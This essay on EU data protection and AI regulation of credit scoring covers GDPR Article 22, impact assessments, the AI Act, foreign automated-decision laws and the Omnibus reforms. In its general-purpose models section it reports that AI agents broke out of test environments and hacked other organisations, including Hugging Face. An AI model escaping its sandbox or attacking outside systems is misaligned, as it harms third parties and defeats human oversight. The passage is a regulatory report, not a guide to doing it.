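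Next the agency needs training data. It can easily satisfy purpose limitation if it uses repayment records that banks supplied for credit checks. Phone bills or shopping records are more doubtful. The agency would have to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, the consequences for people and the safeguards. If the purposes are incompatible, it needs consent or a law that permits the reuse. The agency can't rely on the GDPR's rule that statistical work is compatible with the original purpose. Training a model is statistical work, but the preamble excludes work whose results support decisions about particular people, as credit scores do.

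Data minimisation conflicts with machine learning more directly. More data often improve a model, and developers may not know which of several hundred variables matter until they have trained it. For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026) interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries, some of whom had faced this problem. One strongly encouraged minimisation but weighed it against a model's accuracy, fairness and robustness, and would stop a project if the overall risk was high. Another said minimisation had always meant using what is necessary and proportionate to the goal, not the least data possible.

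The second reading is legally correct, but it leaves a lot undecided. The agency could train its model with and without a set of variables, and drop them if they barely improve the predictions. Someone would still have to decide how much improvement justifies, say, five more years of bank records, and the GDPR sets no threshold. Minimisation can also make discrimination harder to detect. To check whether a score disadvantages an ethnic minority, the agency needs to know or estimate who belongs to it, and the GDPR restricts the use of that information. The AI Act permits some use of such data to correct bias.

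The accuracy of the model's input data is straightforward to judge. If the agency lists a debt that OQ has already paid, the entry is wrong and she can have it corrected. An individual forecast is harder to prove wrong. Suppose the model gives 1,000 people a 10 percent risk of default, and 100 of them default. The forecast was accurate for the group, and none of the 900 who repaid can show that their own score was false. They could more easily object that the agency used outdated records or a poor statistical method.

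Fairness is harder still because the GDPR does not define it. Under the preamble, controllers who profile people should use appropriate statistical procedures and prevent discriminatory effects, but a well-designed score can pass one reasonable test of fairness and fail another. For example, a model might sort two groups of 1,000 applicants each into a low-risk band, where 5 percent default, and a high-risk band, where 45 percent default. These rates are the same for both groups, but the model places 100 people from group A in the high-risk band and 500 from group B.

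If lenders refuse everyone in the high-risk band, they turn away 55 of the 910 people in group A who would have repaid, or 6 percent. In group B they turn away 275 of 750, or 37 percent. A given score indicates the same risk of default in both groups, but reliable borrowers in group B are six times as likely to be refused. As long as the groups default at different rates, an imperfect score of this kind cannot both indicate the same risk in each group and lead to equal refusal rates for reliable borrowers. The GDPR requires the agency to treat people fairly but doesn't specify which kind of equality counts. Under the accountability principle, the agency must at least be able to defend its choice, and a regulator can demand its records without waiting for a complaint.

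Lenders that use the score become controllers for their own part in the decision. The agency and the lenders must inform applicants about the processing, and Article 22 may require human review. The agency must also keep checking the model, since a recession or a change in lending can make old patterns useless.

Storage limitation can hinder this later review. The agency must delete data it no longer needs, but it may then be unable to reconstruct why it rated someone badly two years ago. Deletion is normally a protection, but it can also make a decision harder to challenge, as when SCHUFA argued that it had already erased OQ's score. A restricted archive for disputes would be a sensible compromise, and the GDPR allows controllers to keep data they need for legal claims.

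### The impact assessment

A controller is supposed to work through these conflicts in a data protection impact assessment, or DPIA, before processing begins. Article 35 requires one whenever processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if it uses new technologies. Three kinds of processing always require an assessment: systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects; large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records; and large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places. National regulators publish lists of further cases.

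The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) lists other warning signs, including scoring, combining datasets, using data on vulnerable people, and processing that can prevent someone from getting a service or contract. As a rule of thumb, regulators consider a DPIA necessary when two such signs are present, and credit scoring has at least four.

A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out measures against those risks. In the EDPB's template, controllers have to justify each item of data and how long they keep it, and list their measures for each principle in Article 5 and for data protection by design under Article 25. They record harms that could occur when the system works as planned separately from those that malfunctions or security breaches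 could cause. This distinction is useful for credit scoring because, although a leak could also harm someone like OQ, the main risk to her is being refused a loan when the system works as planned.

The controller must seek advice from its data protection officer, if it has one, and the views of the people affected "where appropriate". It must review the DPIA when the risks change. If the DPIA shows that the processing would still be high-risk despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the regulator first. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law. The EU regulator can extend this by six weeks for complex cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 36 GDPR Prior consultation* shows the same eight-week period in the UK version. If the regulator does not respond in time, it can still intervene later and even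 prohibit the processing, according to the recitals reproduced by the law firm Alston & Bird.

In theory, the DPIA connects both halves of binary governance, an idea Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri develop in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*. An agency that has properly examined how its model works and whom it could harm should be better able to explain a score to an applicant. But the same agency decides whether the remaining risk is high, so it can avoid consulting the regulator by overrating its own safeguards.

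### Box-ticking and secrecy

The best data on the quality of DPIAs come from the EU's own institutions, which follow a regulation with nearly the same requirements as the GDPR. *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024) presents the European Data Protection Supervisor's review of 79 assessments from the institutions it regulates. Of these, 37 did not adequately assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms. Many relied too heavily on information security methods, which are good at identifying threats from hackers but not harm from a system that works as intended. Only three documented any consultation with representatives of the people affected.

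The Supervisor had asked EU institutions for recent assessments after which they had decided not to consult it. Several explained that they had never consulted it because their safeguards always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The Supervisor had expected few consultations, but more than it received. The sample cannot show how well private companies do, but it is not encouraging that EU institutions struggle with a procedure so close to the one EU law requires of everyone else.

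Employers in the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, did no better when the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined automated hiring. The ICO's *DPIAs* reports that several employers had not realised they needed a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Some assessments were out of date, and others had been signed with their risk sections left empty. One employer used a chatbot to interview applicants and decide automatically who would get a further interview. Its DPIA rated the remaining risk "very high", yet the employer neither reduced the risk nor consulted the ICO.

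The interviews by Wairimu and colleagues help explain such results. Several participants said that organisations carry out the assessment as an afterthought, when the system is already hard to change. One warned that people may avoid a full DPIA by answering "no" to a broad preliminary question, such as whether a project uses personal data. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criteria for judging whether a finished assessment was good enough. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and recommendations, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the accounts are detailed and fit the regulators' findings.

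Better forms may help a little. Focus group participants in *Changes in Conducting Data Protection Risk Assessment and After GDPR implementation* (2023) found manuals and templates useful mainly for demonstrating compliance, and less so for thinking about data protection. García Sánchez reports that checklists work best if they include full instructions and examples and require the controller to justify each ticked box.

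The EDPB consulted on its template until June 2026, and national regulators plan to adopt the final version or make their own templates compatible with it. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Data Omnibus would also have the EDPB draw up common lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA. The member states agreed their position on the Omnibus in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

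No template will solve the problem of secrecy, because the GDPR does not require controllers to publish DPIAs. Under the EDPB's template, a controller must indicate whether it intends to publish, but it can tick "No". Ten of the 21 professionals who discussed external publication with Wairimu and colleagues said it did not happen, and five said they did publish. Eleven said they rarely or never involved data subjects, for reasons including cost, confidentiality and clients who saw no point in it. Only eight EU institutions had a policy of publishing their assessments.

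This confirms Kaminski's objection. A company should discuss its impact assessment with the regulator and outsiders such as the people affected, but under the GDPR the assessment is mostly an internal document. OQ had no right to read an assessment of SCHUFA's scoring method, although she would probably have learned more about the system from it than from her own file.

DPIAs still have some value. Participants told Wairimu and colleagues that the process helps managers find out what is going on in a large organisation, and regulators can penalise companies that skip it. The DPO Centre's *The DPIA* (2026) reports that the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million over its handling of children's data. One finding was that Reddit had not assessed the risks to children in a DPIA before January 2025, though it had also failed to check users' ages properly. Still, Wairimu and colleagues think there is little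 solid evidence of the benefits of impact assessments. A country that wants to copy the DPIA should probably add a duty to publish at least a summary.

### Automated-decision rules outside the EU

Brazil, China, Quebec, the United Kingdom and California have adopted rules on automated decisions, but none has the same rule as the EU. The table shows the rules in each as of December 2026.

| Law | Trigger | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Right to refuse or opt out | Status |
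|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated; legal or similarly significant effect | When the controller collects or obtains the data | Meaningful information about the logic involved | Yes, where a contract or consent permits the decision | Prohibited unless a contract, law or explicit consent permits it | Applies since 2018; amendments under negotiation |
| Brazil: LGPD Article 20 | Solely automated; affects the person's interests | No separate notice in Article 20 | Criteria and procedures on request, subject to trade secrets | Review, but not necessarily by a human | No | In force since 2020 |
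| China: PIPL Article 24 | Automated decision with a major effect on rights and interests | General duty of transparency | On request | Not expressly | Can refuse a solely automated decision | In force since 2021 |
| Quebec: section 12.1, added by Law 25 | Exclusively automated; no minimum effect | With the decision at the latest | Reasons and main factors on request | Can put their case to an employee able to review the decision | No | In force since 2023 |
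| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement; legal or similarly significant effect | Information about the decision | Information about the decision | Yes | Generally no; restrictions for sensitive data | In force since February 2026 |
| California: automated decision technology rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making; significant decision | Before use | On request | One way to avoid offering an opt-out | Yes, with three exceptions | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |

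Brazil's general data protection law, the LGPD, resembles the GDPR in its legal grounds, principles and rights, but its Article 20 offers less protection on the decisive question of human review. The 2018 text promised review by a natural person. The government removed those words before the law took effect, and in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed an attempt by Congress to restore human review. A rejected borrower can therefore demand a review, but it may be automated too. The LGPD does improve on the GDPR in its treatment of trade secrets. If a company withholds its criteria as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination, which would have been valuable to OQ.

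China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) lets people demand an explanation and refuse a decision that a company makes solely by automated means. It also requires an impact assessment for automated decisions. Unlike the GDPR's rule, Article 24 bans unreasonable differences in price and other trading conditions. The ban followed complaints that Chinese platforms charged loyal customers more. China did not copy the independent authority that the Charter requires to supervise data protection. Its main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is part of the party-state, whose own use of data most needs supervision.

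In Quebec, a company may make automated decisions as long as it informs people and lets them respond. Uzan-Naulin points out that the regulator can impose a financial penalty if the company does neither. Quebec's rule covers even minor decisions, and its right to the "reasons and the principal factors" behind a decision is clearer than anything in the text of the GDPR. The word "exclusively" in Quebec's rule raises the same difficulty as the GDPR's "solely" did for OQ. Uzan-Naulin expected Quebec's courts to follow the Court of Justice's broad reading, though in early 2024 neither the parliamentary debates nor the regulator's guidelines settled this. The provincial government did take the view that the rule still applies when human involvement has no real impact on the decision.

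The UK kept the GDPR's vocabulary, but since 5 February 2026 its law has allowed automated decisions subject to safeguards, rather than banning them unless an exception applies, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a British lender can generally automate its decisions without showing that a contract requires it or that the applicant consented. The lender must give applicants information, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

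The UK text is better than the EU's in one respect, since it defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". Having a bank clerk approve whatever the score suggests would probably not qualify. But the definition could change, because ministers can specify by regulation, with Parliament's approval, what counts as meaningful. The ICO's draft guidance treats decisions on access to credit as significant, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. Someone in OQ's position would thus keep most of her procedural rights, but she could use them only after the refusal.

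The California Privacy Protection Agency finalised its rules in September 2025. Its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance* gives their general effective date as 1 January 2026. The duties on automated decisions begin a year later, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026). Businesses will then have to notify people before using ADMT for a significant decision, let them opt out and give them access to information about its use. A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, stresses that this person must have real authority to override the result.

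The rules also require some businesses to carry out risk assessments, so California has adopted parts of both halves of binary governance. But the rules cover only businesses, and the underlying privacy statute excludes most of the work of credit reporting agencies and personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law. If a bank refused a Californian a loan, the applicant would depend mainly on federal credit law, which since the 1970s has required lenders to give their main reasons for a refusal.

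Other countries have thus widely adopted notice and some way to respond, but the EU's prohibition in principle has spread least. The duties that apply without a complaint have spread unevenly. Bronstein (2022) finds that South Africa's data protection act contains the GDPR's direct commands but few of its mechanisms for collaboration, and has no equivalent of the DPIA, which weakens its control of automated profiling. If Kaminski is right that individual rights and systemic duties depend on each other, a country that copies only part of the model may lose much of the benefit of that part.

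### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's ability to set rules for the rest of the world without negotiating them. Companies accept strict EU standards because they cannot afford to lose the European market. They apply those standards everywhere if running separate versions of a product would cost more. Foreign legislators may adopt similar rules, partly because companies that already comply want their local competitors to face the same costs.

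The mechanism fits some data protection rules well, such as those on how a global platform stores its users' data, but it fits automated lending poorly. Credit agencies build scores for national markets from national records, and an international bank can offer human review in Frankfurt without offering it in São Paulo. Where companies can separate their markets this easily, the EU's rule gives them little reason to change their behaviour elsewhere.

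Legislators have a different but good reason to adopt a law like the GDPR. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, but the Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country whose law gives essentially equivalent protection. The country's rule on automated decisions does not have to be identical, however. The Commission renewed its approval of the UK in December 2025, after the UK Parliament had passed the more permissive rules.

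Brazil is the closest example of the Brussels effect, because so much of the LGPD follows the European structure. But a 2011 Brazilian law on credit records already gave consumers a right to have solely automated decisions reviewed. The EU may have inspired that right too, but through the 1995 directive, not the GDPR. Any EU influence on South Africa's act must also have come largely through the directive, because the act dates from 2013, three years before the EU adopted the GDPR. In China, European concepts are easy to recognise, but the pricing rule was a response to a domestic complaint and the system of supervision is China's own. Quebec amended a private-sector privacy law dating from the 1990s. The UK inherited the GDPR from its EU membership and loosened it after leaving, so its law is better evidence of how long EU influence lasts than of how it spreads.

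California is the most disputed case. Democracy Journal's *Democracy and Technology* says many people called the state's 2018 privacy act "the American GDPR", and the two laws share a broad definition of personal data and a similar set of basic rights. California's later definition of profiling follows the GDPR's almost word for word. But *Governing Data* places the new rules in the American tradition of "notice and choice", under which a business tells people what it is doing and leaves them to object. The rules describe the problem in European terms but rely mainly on the opt-out, which belongs to that American tradition.

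## The case for regulating risks and collective harms

The Court of Justice considered SCHUFA's scoring only because OQ complained after a lender had refused her. Two sets of critics think the law should not depend on such complaints. One would regulate AI systems as risky products and check them before anyone uses them, as the EU does with medical devices. The other argues that much of the harm falls on groups, and that an individual borrower often can't see or stop it.

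### AI systems as risky products

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes its structure from product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements before selling it. The Act's rules become stricter as the risk increases. It bans a few practices, regulates "high-risk" systems in detail, requires chatbots and some other systems to disclose that they are AI, and leaves most software alone.

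The bans in Article 5 cover, among other things, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment and predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality. In July 2026 the EU added two more through the AI Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market systems designed to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A product ban lets a regulator act against the tool before there is a victim, whereas data protection law might help a victim have an image deleted.

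High-risk systems include AI safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers parts of education, recruitment, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. It also includes assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. A company may argue that a listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision. But this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so a credit agency can't use it.

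A credit agency might still argue that its score does not come from AI. Under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an AI system "infers" from its input how to generate outputs, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A formula whose weights an analyst chose by hand would probably fall outside the Act, while a machine-learning model would fall inside it. The GDPR covers both, which is an advantage because a lender can refuse someone a loan just as unfairly with a crude formula as with a neural network.

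### Providers, deployers and human oversight

Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data for bias, write technical documentation and tell customers how accurate the system is. It must also register the system in an EU database, report serious incidents and assess whether the system conforms to the Act. For credit scoring, the provider does this assessment itself. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

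The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to trained people with the authority to intervene. It must also inform people when a system on the Annex III list makes a decision about them or helps to make one. This goes further than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

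Splitting duties this way could recreate OQ's problem. If a bank runs a scoring model bought from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. But if SCHUFA runs the model and sends the bank only a score, the bank could argue that it does not use an AI system at all. A court might reject this argument, as the Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's claim that only its clients made decisions, but someone would first have to bring a case.

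Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, override a result and stop the system. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, offers human intervention in a decision about one person. A bank might comply with Article 14 by having staff watch for unusual patterns and suspend the model if necessary, without anyone opening OQ's file. Both rules depend on people being able to recognise a machine's mistakes, which is far from certain.

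### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system. It applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for every use in Annex III except critical infrastructure. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. A private bank therefore needs a FRIA to score loan applicants, but a private company that screens job applicants generally does not. It's hard to see why, since being turned down for a job can do at least as much damage as being refused a loan.

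A FRIA has six parts. The deployer describes how it will use the system, for how long and how often, and which categories of people and groups the system is likely to affect. It then sets out the specific risks of harm to them, its arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The FRIA overlaps with the GDPR's impact assessment (DPIA), but the two have different strengths:

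| | DPIA (GDPR Article 35) | FRIA (AI Act Article 27) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The controller | Certain deployers of high-risk AI |
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to create a high risk | First use of a covered system |
| Necessity and proportionality | Must be assessed | Not among the six parts |
| People affected | Controller seeks their views "where appropriate" | No duty to consult them |
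| Regulator | Consulted only if a high risk remains | Normally notified of the results |
| Publication | Not required | Summary in a public database for most public authorities, but not for banks |

The FRIA improves on the DPIA by explicitly covering groups and by requiring deployers to send the results to a regulator even if they consider the risk low. Its main weakness is that Article 27 does not expressly require deployers to ask whether they should use the system at all.

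*Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems*, as amended by the AI Omnibus, lets a deployer that has already covered a point in its DPIA refer to the relevant passage or copy it into the FRIA. The AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI supervision, must also provide a questionnaire to simplify the work. Avoiding duplication is sensible, but a deployer that copies from a poor DPIA, like many of those the European Data Protection Supervisor reviewed, will get a poor FRIA. CADE Project's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide* describes a guide by the two non-profit organisations to help deployers use the FRIA for real decisions instead of treating it as a formality.

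Article 77 of the AI Act lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documentation created under the Act if they need it for their work. Under the AI Omnibus, they must request it from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that checks AI systems under the Act. Where necessary, that regulator must get the documents from the company without undue delay. Rights bodies also keep any powers they have under other laws to ask companies directly. An equality body could use Article 77 to investigate a credit model that no applicant had complained about. Campaigners, journalists and applicants do not have this access.

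### The delay

Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. For the uses in Annex III, the AI Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The duty to carry out a FRIA follows the same timetable.

If a company introduces a high-risk system before the relevant date, the rules apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A credit agency could therefore launch a model in November 2027 and keep using it under the old rules. If the agency retrained the model on new data every year, it would probably argue that the design had stayed the same.

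The European Union justified the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards were late and Member States had been slow to set up their regulators. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objects in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that the EU reopened the law before many of its safeguards had taken effect. It fears that companies will learn to wait until a rule is about to apply and then call it too difficult. Companies did have little guidance on how to comply, but the AI Act never made standards a condition of compliance. People refused credit before December 2027 will go without the delayed safeguards, though they keep their rights under the GDPR, which the Act leaves in place.

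### General-purpose models

A product law based on intended use is hard to apply to a model that can write poems, assess loan applications and attack computer networks. The AI Act therefore sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must document the model, give information to businesses that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for systemic risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

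The AI Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of many applications that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. This should prevent the same product from facing 27 different investigations. The Office can inspect premises, order a company to give it access to a system, and impose fines.

Security incidents in mid-2026 led to the first test of the rules for models. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In October the Commission asked both companies for information. In early December it was still assessing their replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3 percent of annual sales.

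These incidents show what risk regulation adds to data protection law. The victims were organisations, and the GDPR is relevant only if the agents reached personal data, but the Commission did not have to wait for a data subject to complain. However, the AI Act was designed for products on the market and may not cover a model that does damage before its release. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

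### Harm without an error

Regulating risk also helps with harms that can't be seen in any one person's data. Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 past borrowers, half of them women. Of these borrowers, 1,000 had been out of work for a year or more, and 17 percent of that group defaulted, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10 percent, so it will refuse all future applicants who have been out of work that long.

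Of those 1,000 borrowers, 400 women and 400 men had lost their jobs, and 20 percent of each group defaulted. The other 200, of whom 180 were women, had taken parental leave. Only 5 percent of them defaulted, the same rate as for people without a gap. If future applicants resemble past borrowers, the lender will refuse 580 of every 5,000 women and 420 of every 5,000 men, even though women and men default at the same rate of 6.2 percent.

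Every file in this example can be accurate and lawful under data protection rules. A mother returning from leave did have the gap, and it does predict default across all borrowers. If she asks for her data, she will find nothing to correct. A human reviewer might make an exception for her, but the model would still refuse other parents.

The lender could solve the problem by recording why people had stopped working. It would then refuse only those who had lost their jobs, 400 women and 400 men. But this would require more personal data, which data minimisation discourages. Discrimination law could help too, because a rule that disadvantages women without good justification can be unlawful even if sex is not one of its criteria. To bring such a claim, though, the mother would need some evidence that the model refuses more women than men.

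The AI Act would require the provider to look for this kind of bias in the training data, and the lender's FRIA should identify parents returning from leave as an affected group. The AI Omnibus also makes bias testing easier by letting more companies use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They may not pass the sensitive data on and must delete it after correcting the bias. This permission previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers and other AI systems, but the extension does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

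### The limits of individual rights

Solove, in *The Limitations of Privacy Rights*, argues that individual rights can play only a supporting role, partly because exercising them is endless work. Credit reports constantly gain new entries, so a careful borrower would have to check every agency's file repeatedly, and credit agencies are only a few of the organisations that hold data about her. She would also have to judge risks that even experts can't predict, since nobody knows how companies will use the data in future. If she gives up, some commentators will take this as evidence that people don't care about privacy.

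Rights can also distract regulators, because procedural violations are easier to see than a biased model. Solove points out that most of California's published examples of early enforcement under its consumer privacy law involved inadequate notices, missing opt-out links and unanswered requests.

Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale also argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation of an algorithm may create only an illusion of control, because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use one. The burden of challenging a decision is also unequal. Someone who urgently needs a loan to repair the car she drives to work is less able to spend years in court than someone borrowing for a holiday home. Edwards and Veale saw more promise in the GDPR's other tools, such as impact assessments, certification and data protection by design.

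Solove would likewise put more weight on organisations' duties. *The Doomed Quest for Individual Privacy* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) summarises his argument that the law should make credit agencies keep accurate records instead of relying on borrowers to find errors, with the right to correction as an occasional backstop. This argument is persuasive for errors, but accurate records are a means to good decisions, and the parental leave example shows that they do not guarantee a fair one.

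Solove's remaining objection is that people's data are interrelated. For example, someone who shares their genetic data also reveals information about their relatives. Viljoen (2021) bases *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* on this point, arguing that companies collect data mainly to learn about populations. They then apply what they learn to anyone with the same features, so data create a relation between people who may never meet.

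Viljoen's main example involves tattoos. The FBI gave 19 companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of tattoos, collected from prisoners and people under arrest, to develop recognition technology. Viljoen imagines a company that uses such images to build a tool for identifying gang members. The tool could label a man a gang member because his tattoo resembles those of prisoners he has never met. He can't exercise rights over the prisoners' images, and a prisoner who consented to their use would be consenting to something that mostly affects other people.

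Credit scoring works the same way. Other borrowers' behaviour shaped OQ's score, and her repayments may now affect someone else's. Individual consent cannot represent everyone with a stake in this exchange. Viljoen concludes that data collection can wrong people by creating or worsening inequality between groups, as well as by reducing personal autonomy, and that decisions about data therefore need more democratic institutions.

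That diagnosis is convincing, but designing a remedy is much harder. Borrowers' interests conflict, because a variable that hurts people with career breaks may lower interest rates for others. An elected legislature could set broad limits but could hardly approve each variable. A body that represented borrowers in decisions about scoring might do better, though it would need access to the model and the power to change the scoring.

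In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that European law protects the data collected about people better than what companies infer from it. In *YS* (2014), for instance, the Court of Justice held that the facts about an applicant in an immigration file were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017), it accepted that exam answers and an examiner's comments were personal data, but said a candidate could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers. Wachter and Mittelstadt conclude that people have little control over how organisations evaluate them.

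They propose that companies should have to justify high-risk inferences in advance. A lender would have to explain why a type of data is an acceptable basis for an inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. Germany's credit scoring statute already covers part of this by requiring data to be demonstrably relevant. But the employment gap would pass that test, so acceptability matters more. A mother could argue that lenders should not treat parental leave like unemployment, even if the model's forecast is correct on average. The proposal still relies on individuals to bring these challenges, though the duty to justify inferences in advance would also protect people who never complain.

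### The rights-based reply

Defenders of rights answer that product rules give an injured person few rights to rely on. Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act, unlike the GDPR, does not give them a right to take a regulator to court for failing to act. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions, but the Act itself provides no compensation. The Commission proposed separate rules on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, and the EU's revised product liability law covers harms such as injury and property damage, not a wrongly refused loan. If SCHUFA had broken the AI Act, the state could have fined it, but the Act would not have entitled OQ to compensation.

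Their other main objection is that technical standards will settle questions of value. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that its system meets the requirements they cover. European standards bodies, in which industry is strongly represented, draft these standards. Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that these bodies would end up deciding questions of fundamental rights with little public participation. In the lending example, a standard could specify how to measure the difference between refusing 580 women and 420 men, but whether that difference is acceptable is a political and legal question that engineers have no special authority to answer.

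The GDPR doesn't answer this objection either, since it leaves fairness undefined. A standard at least gives people a common text to criticize, and it applies to every provider that relies on it. The objection is therefore a better argument for opening up the drafting process than for doing without standards.

Defenders of the GDPR also point out that it is less individualistic than its critics suggest. Under Article 80, people can ask a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and Member States may let such organisations act without being asked. In *Meta Platforms Ireland* (2022), the Court of Justice confirmed that a consumer association could sue under such a national rule without naming an affected person. A 2020 EU directive also lets approved organisations bring actions for groups of consumers, including over breaches of the GDPR. The AI Act extended that directive to its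 own rules, and the AI Omnibus brought this change into effect on 27 July 2026. Consumer groups will therefore be able to challenge some breaches of the AI Act, which weakens the claim that product rules offer injured people nothing.

Collective actions address the problem Edwards and Veale raise better than the one Viljoen raises. An association can supply the time, money and expertise that a borrower lacks, but it must still show that the lender broke a rule. In the parental leave example, it would have to persuade a court that processing can be unfair even when the data are accurate and the statistical link is valid. The GDPR's preamble, which calls for preventing discriminatory effects, supports this argument. But even a successful case would not give borrowers a say in designing the next model. The AI Act does not give them one either, because it lets the provider judge first what risk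 is acceptable.

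## The case for loosening the GDPR

SCHUFA and its clients faced five years of legal uncertainty while OQ waited for a ruling. Business groups, several governments and the European Commission think such uncertainty and the cost of compliance hold back European AI. Their main remedy is the Commission's draft Data Omnibus.

### The reformers' argument

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the argument prominent in a 2024 report for the Commission, *The future of European competitiveness*. He counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that limits on storing and processing data are expensive to comply with and make it harder to build the large datasets that AI developers need. Data protection was one of several explanations he gave for Europe's weakness, along with high energy prices, a shortage of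 risk capital and a fragmented single market.

One argument for loosening the GDPR is that legal uncertainty is harder on small companies than on large ones. Suppose a Spanish start-up wants to train a fraud detection model on coded payment records from banks in Spain, Germany and Ireland. It has to decide whether the coded records are personal data, whether legitimate interest covers the training, and whether its clients are allowed to block payments automatically. Regulators in the three countries may answer differently, and a serious mistake can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large company can pay for legal opinions and absorb the risk, but the start-up may train its model elsewhere or drop the project.

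Technology associations complain in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* that "overlapping, fragmented, and often contradictory rules" create unnecessary costs. Rijo reports that the EU said its whole digital package, which also included the AI Omnibus, would save €5 billion by 2029 (*Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). That is about €11 per EU resident, which is worth having but too little to explain why Europe has fallen behind in AI. The reformers' case therefore depends mostly on investment and products that the rules discourage.

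Some reformers doubt that changing the GDPR's text will achieve much unless enforcement changes too. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) makes this argument and objects that, by June 2026, the Council had moved much of the reform into explanatory recitals and EDPB guidance, leaving the EDPB stronger than before. A single EDPB opinion could reduce the differences between national regulators, so the objection makes sense only if one also thinks the EDPB reads the GDPR too strictly, as many companies do.

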